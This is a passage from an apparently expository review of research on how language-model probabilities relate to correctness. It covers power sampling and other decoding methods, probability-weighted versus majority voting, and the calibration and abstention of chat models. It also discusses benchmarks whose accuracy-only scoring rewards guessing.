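Zenn and Geiping tested eight decoding methods on six benchmarks, using 14 models: eight from the Qwen3 family, four from Qwen2.5 and two from OLMo 3. (Their paper also gives the number of models as 12 in one place, but it lists 14.) Half of the models are base models, which have only been pretrained, and half are post-trained versions, which were trained further to follow instructions. The Qwen3 models have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

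Besides low-temperature sampling, the methods were beam search, best-of-N, two approximations to power sampling, and three rules that exclude improbable tokens at each step. The benchmarks were MATH500 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU (academic subjects), MedQA (medical examinations), HumanEval (programming) and IFEval (following explicit instructions).

Across different prompts, more probable answers were usually right more often. To measure this, the researchers sorted each model's responses into ten equal groups by log-probability and correlated the groups' average log-probability with their accuracy. Grouping removes much of the noise, so these correlations look stronger than correlations over single responses. The correlation was strongest on MATH500, where it was almost perfect for Qwen3-8B-Base with one of the power samplers. The same model's correlations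 on GPQA, HumanEval, MedQA and MMLU were positive but weaker.

On IFEval, the correlation was negative for base models, often strongly, and slightly positive for post-trained ones. Zenn and Geiping suggest that the base models may have seen little instruction-following text in training. Such models could assign high probability to a response that continues the prompt naturally but breaks the instructions. The decoding method made little difference to any of these correlations.

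Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens hardly changed the rank correlations between prompts, so answer length does not seem to explain the positive results. It could have explained them if hard questions drew long answers, because long answers have low total probabilities.

The relation also tended to be stronger where the model was more accurate. Across models, benchmarks and methods, accuracy correlated with the strength of the relation at 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones. However, the data points cluster by benchmark, so other differences between benchmarks such as MATH500 and IFEval could produce much of this trend.

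Probability was a much poorer guide to accuracy when the researchers changed a method's settings. Moving a setting in one direction almost always made the outputs more probable, but accuracy rose with probability in only about half of the cases and fell in the rest. The researchers found no setting to recommend across models and benchmarks.

The comparison used low-temperature sampling with α = 4 as the baseline and gave every other method its best setting in hindsight. Even with this advantage, no method reliably beat the baseline. Many outputs were both more probable and more accurate, especially on MATH500, but the power samplers also found outputs that were more probable but less accurate. The rules that exclude improbable tokens often produced outputs that were less probable but more accurate.

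In their ICML abstract, Zenn and Geiping are more positive about power sampling. They report that it often gives outputs that are both more probable and more correct than the baseline, while beam search and best-of-N often give more probable but less correct ones. The full paper only partly supports these claims. In it, they found no consistent difference in accuracy between best-of-N and power sampling, and their beam search usually produced less probable outputs, probably because the software adjusted scores for length, which favoured long responses.

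The comparison between answers to the same prompt used 32 responses per prompt, sampled at a temperature of 0.25. The correlations between probability and correctness were spread evenly around zero, with a positive average only on MATH500. They tended to be higher for prompts that the model usually answered correctly, though with much overlap. The low temperature may have weakened the correlations, since it leaves less variation in probability between responses.

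All the main experiments limited responses to 3,072 tokens and switched off the Qwen3 models' "thinking" mode. With thinking on, many responses reached the limit before giving an answer, so the results don't show how probability relates to correctness in models that reason at length.

### Power sampling in practice

Exact power sampling is impossible for long responses because it requires a sum over every possible response. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly revising a response. Their method writes a block of text, picks a random earlier position, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version according to its probability. With α = 4, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 74.8% on MATH500, against 49.6% with ordinary sampling. Low-temperature sampling alone achieved most of that gain, reaching 69.0%. Power sampling also generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary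 sampling. Karan and Du note that maximising likelihood is not necessarily best for reasoning. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a faster approximation that develops many partial responses in parallel, with similar accuracy.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that these approximations never come close to the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation. Whole blocks of text differ in log-probability by tens of nats, so the samplers almost always keep the more probable candidate, whatever the value of α. If so, a simple search for probable responses should do about as well. They tested this prediction and also trained models to match the power distribution directly.

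| Method | Qwen2.5-7B base, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B base, GPQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline sampling | 39.0% | 28.6% | 73.1% | 35.9% |
| Low temperature | 63.1% | 31.4% | 75.4% | 35.1% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 31.9% | 76.9% | 35.8% |
| Best-of-N by total log-probability | 62.6% | 32.2% | 75.9% | 36.5% |
| Best-of-N by log-probability per token | 67.2% | 32.2% | 77.0% | 36.5% |
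| Keeping the most probable partial responses every 64 tokens | 70.0% | 29.7% | 76.9% | 32.6% |
| Training to match the power distribution | Collapsed | Collapsed | 78.4% | 41.0% |

A search that kept the most probable partial responses matched Power-SMC on MATH500, which supports the argument. On GPQA, the Instruct model did worse with this search than with baseline sampling, as we would expect if probability is a poor guide to which answer to a science question is right.

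Training gave the best results for the Instruct model but made the base model's responses far too short. The power distribution favours short responses for the same reason that wide beams favoured empty translations. Talwar and colleagues conclude that the approximate samplers avoid this failure because they do not sample exactly from that distribution. Instruct models may be less prone to it because their earlier training taught them how long an answer should be.

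Power sampling can also fail without shortening the output. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found that Qwen3-4B-Base scored 10.0% on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, both with Karan and Du's method and with standard sampling. Across all the AIME problems tested, the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition roughly doubled. Repetitive text can be very probable, as in the looping answers described earlier.

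### Why majority votes often beat weighted votes

Majority voting, used earlier as a training reward, can also pick a final answer from several samples without any training. Probability-weighted voting gives more probable responses more weight. Zenn and Geiping found that this mostly did worse than a plain majority vote on low-temperature samples. If probability is unrelated to correctness among the answers to one prompt, the weights add no useful information and make the result noisier by concentrating the vote on a few responses.

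A majority vote already accounts for probability, because a model produces its more probable responses more often. Weighting each response by its probability counts that probability twice. In expectation, with many samples, the weighted vote gives the same totals as a majority vote among responses from power sampling with α = 2.

Counting probability twice can improve single answers while making the vote worse. In the invented example below, three different responses lead to the right answer, but the most probable single response leads to a wrong one.

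| Final answer | Responses that lead to it | Probability of each response | Share under ordinary sampling | Share with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 3 | 0.10 | 30% | 40% |
| Main wrong answer | 1 | 0.20 | 20% | 53% |
| 50 other wrong answers together | 50 | 0.01 | 50% | 7% |

Sharpening raises the chance that a single sampled answer is right from 30% to 40%, because it removes most of the scattered mistakes. But a vote over many samples now selects the most common wrong answer.

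Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found the same pattern in real models. In one representative setting, they weighted responses the way power sampling with α = 4 would. This raised the average share of correct responses from 0.433 to 0.464, but the right answer's average lead over its strongest rival fell from 0.132 to −0.072. With eight responses per problem, weighted voting did worse than unweighted voting in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. In the worst case, a small Nemotron model's score on competition mathematics fell from 34.1% to 15.7%, below the 21.5% it scored with a single response.

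Such weights can be extreme. With α = 4, a response whose log-probability is 2 nats higher gets e^6, or about 400, times the weight, so one response often decides the vote. Yang and colleagues replaced the raw probabilities with ranks and capped the advantage of the top-ranked responses. Their method beat unweighted voting in five settings, tied in one, and was never more than about one percentage point worse.

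Zenn and Geiping found that voting on samples from a power sampler, instead of reweighting ordinary samples, mostly helped the Qwen3 models on MATH500 and hurt them on GPQA and MMLU. Fine-tuning a model on its own probable responses, which resembles the confidence rewards described earlier, also worked best on MATH500.

### When weighted voting helps

Several studies have found that weighted voting does as well as majority voting or slightly better, usually when the weights differ little between responses. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which introduced majority voting over written reasoning, compared voting methods on Google's PaLM-540B. On one of its six tests, majority voting scored 74.4%, weighting by total probability 59.9%, and weighting by the geometric mean of the token probabilities 74.1%. Geometric means differ much less between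 responses than total probabilities do. If two 100-token responses have geometric means of 0.85 and 0.80, their weights differ by only 6%, but their total probabilities differ by a factor of more than 400.

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) also used the geometric mean, but used separate questions to tune how strongly it affected each model's vote. If the scores are useless, this tuning can make the weights almost equal and recover a majority vote. Across nine models and four benchmarks, weighted voting improved accuracy by an average of 1.1% in relative terms with five responses and 0.8% with ten. Between a right and a wrong response to the same question, the right one had the higher score 59.0% of the time, which is a weak signal but better than the 50% expected by chance. Asking the model whether its response was correct, and using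 the probability of "yes" as the weight, raised the figure to 62.3% and improved the vote more.

To avoid counting probability twice, Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, add up the probabilities of the *distinct* responses that lead to each answer and discard answers with very low totals. With enough samples, the sum approaches the answer's true probability under the model. A majority vote estimates the same probability but can need more samples. On four mathematics benchmarks, the method matched majority voting with half as many samples, and improved accuracy by an average of 1.29% with the same number. The theoretical advantage applies mainly when responses repeat. If all the sampled responses are different, as long ones usually are, the sum before discarding is identical to an ordinary probability-weighted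 vote.

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested seven kinds of confidence weighting, including some based on probability, across eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations significantly beat majority voting after correction for the number of tests. Weighted and unweighted votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. The study used 1,171 problems, compared with about 17,000 for Taubenfeld and colleagues, so it could easily have missed gains of around 1%.

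Althoubi also found that the relation can reverse without any change to the model's weights. With Qwen3-8B's thinking mode off, final answers with a higher log-probability were more often correct, but with thinking on, they were more often wrong. A rule for weighting answers that was tuned in one mode could therefore favour wrong answers in the other.

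## How well confidence predicts correctness

Someone using a language model usually sees one answer and has to decide whether to rely on it. A confidence score can help with this decision if it is higher on questions the model gets right than on those it gets wrong, even if it doesn't help choose between several answers to the same question. Chat models' scores often meet this condition, but a score of 0.95 rarely means a 95% chance of being right.

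### Fifteen chat models

*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2025) tested 15 chat models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Each model replied with a letter, and its confidence was the probability it gave that letter, an own-output likelihood. The team measured calibration error using ten bins with equal numbers of answers.

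Most of the models were overconfident, assigning probabilities above 0.95 even where only 60% of their answers were right. The table shows six of these models.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.4% | 0.078 | 0.525 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.1% | 0.322 | 0.693 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.298 | 0.602 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.224 | 0.817 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8% | 0.092 | 0.833 |
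| GPT-4o | 86.6% | 0.167 | 0.842 |

Falcon 7B had the lowest calibration error of all 15 models, but its scores hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Across the models, AUROC, which measures this discrimination, rose with accuracy (a correlation of 0.81), though Mixtral was an exception. Calibration error was unrelated to accuracy (−0.07). Plaut and colleagues therefore expect discrimination, but not calibration, to improve as chat models become more capable. Llama 3.1 70B had less than half the calibration error of Llama 3 70B at similar accuracy, so developers can apparently improve calibration without making a model much more accurate.

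### Deciding when to abstain

Plaut and colleagues also tested whether the scores could tell a model when to abstain, that is, to decline to answer. A right answer earned one point, an abstention nothing, and a wrong answer lost c points. If p is the chance of being right, answering pays on average when p − c(1 − p) is above zero, or

p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 2, a model should answer only if it has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. If its confidence scores were calibrated, two-thirds would also be the right cut-off for them. Suppose instead that an overconfident model gives three scores equally often (the numbers are invented).

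| Confidence | Share of answers that are right | Average points per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 85% | +0.55 |
| 0.95 | 60% | −0.20 |
| 0.80 | 40% | −0.80 |

All three scores are above two-thirds, so anyone who read them as success rates would accept every answer and lose 0.15 points per question. With a cut-off of 0.97, they would gain 0.18 points per question. The scores rank the answers well enough for such a cut-off to work, but they would need some questions with known answers to find it.

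Plaut and colleagues used 20 such questions to set each model's cut-off. With c = 2, abstaining raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 2.5 to 27.9 points per hundred questions, and Llama 3.1 8B's from −11.5 to 18.0. GPT-4o already made few mistakes and gained only 1.5 points. Falcon 7B improved from −111.8 to −5.7, which is still worse than abstaining every time. The method did much worse with only 10 labelled questions.

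### What later training does to confidence

Earlier research suggested that language models were well calibrated. Plaut and colleagues point out that the best-known study, by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022, mainly tested base models. It briefly examined one fine-tuned model and found it badly calibrated. Moon (2026) notes in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that adjusting a single temperature largely removed this miscalibration. Base models can also be badly calibrated. In Zhang and colleagues' demonstration experiments, Llama 30B's calibration error reached 0.29 on questions about everyday situations.

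Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, offer a theoretical reason why later training might harm calibration. Supervised fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy loss, which pulls a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training data, whereas reinforcement learning maximises reward. Suppose a model is asked whether various answers are correct, can't tell them apart, and should reply "Yes" to 70% of them. If it gives "Yes" a probability of q, then

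supervised loss = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.7

average reward = 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1

Reward training therefore favours a model that is certain of "Yes" but right only 70% of the time.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. Its loss for each pair is

loss = −ln σ(β ln(r₁ / r₂))

r₁ and r₂ are the factors by which the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses have changed since training began. σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a setting. Xie and colleagues argue that because the loss depends only on the ratio of r₁ to r₂, DPO does not tie the probabilities to real frequencies. In the example, if "Yes" and "No" start out equally probable, the loss is lowest when the odds of "Yes" are (0.7/0.3)^(1/β). With β = 1 the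 model is calibrated, but with β = 0.1 it gives "Yes" a probability above 0.999.

These results describe where training would end if it fully succeeded. The supervised result also assumes that the training examples represent the questions the model will later face and that the model does not overfit. Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned models, described earlier, became overconfident under ordinary supervised loss. Not every reward causes overconfidence. A reward equal to the log-probability of the right reply would have its best value at q = 0.7, as the supervised loss does.

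To test the argument, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways on the same data, including with GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning. On multiple-choice tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of the permitted labels. On open-ended tasks, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and measured confidence as the probability of "Yes" divided by the total probability of "Yes" and "No". This second score therefore measures the likelihood of a verdict on the answer rather than the likelihood of the answer itself. The table gives averages over seven tasks.

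| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised fine-tuning greatly improved both calibration and discrimination. Only DPO's lower AUROC fits the paper's description of GRPO and DPO as damaging the reliability of confidence. Both methods lowered ECE, which Xie and colleagues attribute to higher accuracy. If average confidence had stayed the same, the accuracy gains would account for most of GRPO's reduction in ECE and about two-thirds of DPO's.

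The experiment shows that supervised fine-tuning can repair calibration, but it can't establish whether reinforcement learning had damaged calibration, because the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning. The training data covered all seven test tasks, including the questions about whether an answer was correct, so the repair might not carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

Moon compared successive stages of training more directly, using four openly released families of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On 500 multiple-choice questions, average confidence minus accuracy was 0.093 higher after preference training than after the supervised stage before it. The four families have related training methods, so their results are not independent. Later training doesn't always leave a model poorly calibrated. Xie and colleagues found that GLM-4 9B, as released, had an ECE below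 0.09 on all four multiple-choice tasks, though it ranged from 0.14 to 0.32 on the open-ended ones.

Better calibration also makes a cut-off easier to adjust. Xie and colleagues had Qwen3-4B answer trivia questions, looking up documents only when its confidence in an answer was below a cut-off. Before fine-tuning, raising the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it looked up from 25% to only 31%, because most scores were close to 0 or 1. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. With a cut-off of 0.7, the fine-tuned model looked up 58% of the questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from looking up all of them.

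### When answer length biases the test

When models write their own answers, an answer's length can affect both its confidence score and its grade, a problem that multiple-choice tests avoid. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and a model writes "The capital of France is Paris". This answer is right, but it usually has a lower total probability than "Paris" alone. ROUGE-L, an automatic measure of word overlap, also gives it 0.29 instead of 1, so a grader that requires 0.5 would mark it wrong. The low confidence score then appears to have predicted a mistake, although the answer was right.

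A grader biased against long answers can make a useless confidence score look reliable. Suppose a model gives 50 short answers, all with the same high confidence, and 50 long ones, all with the same low confidence, and 70% of each group are right. The true AUROC is 0.5. If the grader marks all the long answers wrong, the measured AUROC rises to 0.88.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) found this bias in practice. The researchers tested eight confidence scores and seven kinds of grader, using four models and four question sets. The table gives rank correlations for two scores based on own-output likelihood. A positive correlation in the last two columns means that more confident answers received better grades.

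| Confidence score | Correlation with answer length | Correlation with ROUGE-L grade (cut-off 0.5) | Correlation with grade from a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total probability | −0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Perplexity (lower means more confident) | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.2 |

Total probability appears to predict correctness much better than perplexity when ROUGE-L grades the answers, but slightly worse when a language model grades them. ROUGE-L grades correlated with answer length at −0.5, while the language model's grades showed no correlation with length. Under graders based on word overlap, answer length alone did about as well as established confidence scores.

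Santilli and colleagues had people label 450 answers to find out which graders to trust. The language-model grader agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with one another. ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.5, which several earlier studies had used, agreed with the people no more often than chance.

The team also proved that random grading errors pull AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any confidence score, while errors related to the score bias the comparison. Length is only one possible cause of these related errors. A language-model grader might, for example, give higher marks to a writing style that also goes with high stated confidence. The team therefore recommends checking such graders against human labels before using them on a new task.

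### Why accuracy alone rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give no credit for recognising uncertainty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this encourages hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Developers who select models by accuracy will therefore tend to favour those that guess.

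Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last row is calculated from their figures.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Right when told always to answer | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| Points per 100 questions if a wrong answer loses one point | −4.8 | −56.2 |

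o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini on the ordinary test, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the instructions required an answer to every question, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so its lower score on the ordinary test came from abstaining rather than from knowing less. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little.

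They also argue that pretraining encourages false statements even if the training text contains none. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones. A pretrained model can serve as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of statements in E. Kalai and colleagues test this classifier on an equal mixture of statements drawn from the training distribution and randomly chosen errors, and prove that

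generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The generation error rate is the chance that a statement the model produces is false. δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives the accepted statements and their total probability in the training distribution. Pretraining should make δ small, because if δ were large, rescaling the probabilities would lower the loss.

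The proof considers the two kinds of classification error separately. Each false statement that the classifier accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model will sometimes generate it. When the classifier rejects valid statements, the model has given them too little probability. If δ is small, the model must give about as much probability as those statements are missing to other rejected statements, most of which are false.

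For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the theory gives an approximate minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should be wrong about at least 20% of them. Likelihood here is measured on general text, and calibration means that the model's probabilities match how common statements are in that text. Later training can teach a model to abstain. This breaks the match, but the model's confidence scores can still match its accuracy.

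Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer, c, in the prompt, so that a model can work out when to answer and when to abstain. To see which methods would score best under different scoring rules, they asked four leading models each SimpleQA question twice and had the model abstain if its two answers disagreed. The table gives average scores when the prompt didn't mention the scoring rule.

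| Model | Accuracy, without check | Accuracy, with check | Score with c = 1, without check | Score with c = 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised its score when mistakes carried a penalty. When the prompt did state the rule, the check helped at every penalty tested, including zero. But the method was different at zero penalty, where the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 or 9 points, which is worse than never answering.

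The experiment shows what a scoring rule would reward, but it doesn't measure how much past scoring has caused models to guess. GPT-5-mini often abstains, which shows that developers can train a model to do so even though most benchmarks don't reward it.

### Replies to the guessing argument

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) agrees with the argument but finds it stronger for multiple-choice tests. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. On an open question, guessing improves the score only if the model has some idea of the answer. Even then the incentive to guess may be tiny, since a random guess at a birthday is right once in 365 tries.

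Changing the incentive during training seems to change behaviour. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) used reinforcement learning with an added reward for abstaining. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

A more serious problem is that a model may not act on a scoring rule stated in the prompt. Moon tested this on 12 checkpoints from the four open model families, telling each model to answer only if its chance of being right exceeded a threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 *lowered* the rate by 0.8 percentage points, so the models were responding to the wording rather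 than the threshold.

Poor estimates of their own accuracy cannot fully explain this. In another test, Moon showed the models a proposed answer, stated its probability of being correct, and asked them to apply the rule. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.037. Kalai and colleagues found that the leading models they tested did abstain more as the stated threshold rose, so this failure may be specific to smaller models. Even so, a high abstention rate alone doesn't show that a model abstains based on how likely it is to be right.

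### What a test of confidence should report

An evaluation should first report accuracy and the share of questions answered, since a model can make fewer mistakes by answering fewer questions. Calibration error means little without accuracy. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error. AUROC measures how well the confidence score ranks correct answers above wrong ones, but someone who plans to use a cut-off also needs to know how many answers pass it and how many of those are right.

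The share of accepted answers that are right can change with the questions, even if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones equally well. Suppose a confidence cut-off accepts 80% of a model's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. If the model gets 80% of questions right, 91% of the accepted answers are right. If it gets only 40% right on a harder set, the figure drops to 64%. Evaluators should therefore set the cut-off on one set of questions and report results on another that differs in the ways real use is likely to differ.

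Moon ran a test of this kind, in which software outside the model compared a recalibrated confidence score with the threshold to decide whether to give the answer. When the recalibration used labelled answers from the test questions, the software clearly did better than the models' own decisions at a threshold of 0.5. When the recalibration used TriviaQA and the test used PopQA, a different set of trivia questions, the software did worse than the models' own decisions at a threshold of 0.75.

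A test should also report results separately for each kind of question, because a confidence score can help distinguish right answers from wrong ones across a mixture of questions without doing so within any one kind. Suppose a model gives 100 easy questions a confidence of 0.9 and gets 90 right, then gives 100 hard questions a confidence of 0.5 and gets 30 right. The AUROC over all 200 is 0.81, but within each group it is 0.5, because every answer in the group has the same score. A company that used the model only for the hard questions would learn nothing from its confidence about which answers to check. Plaut and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating AUROC separately for each dataset before averaging. They found it much lower on WinoGrande than on the other datasets, although the models were about as accurate there.
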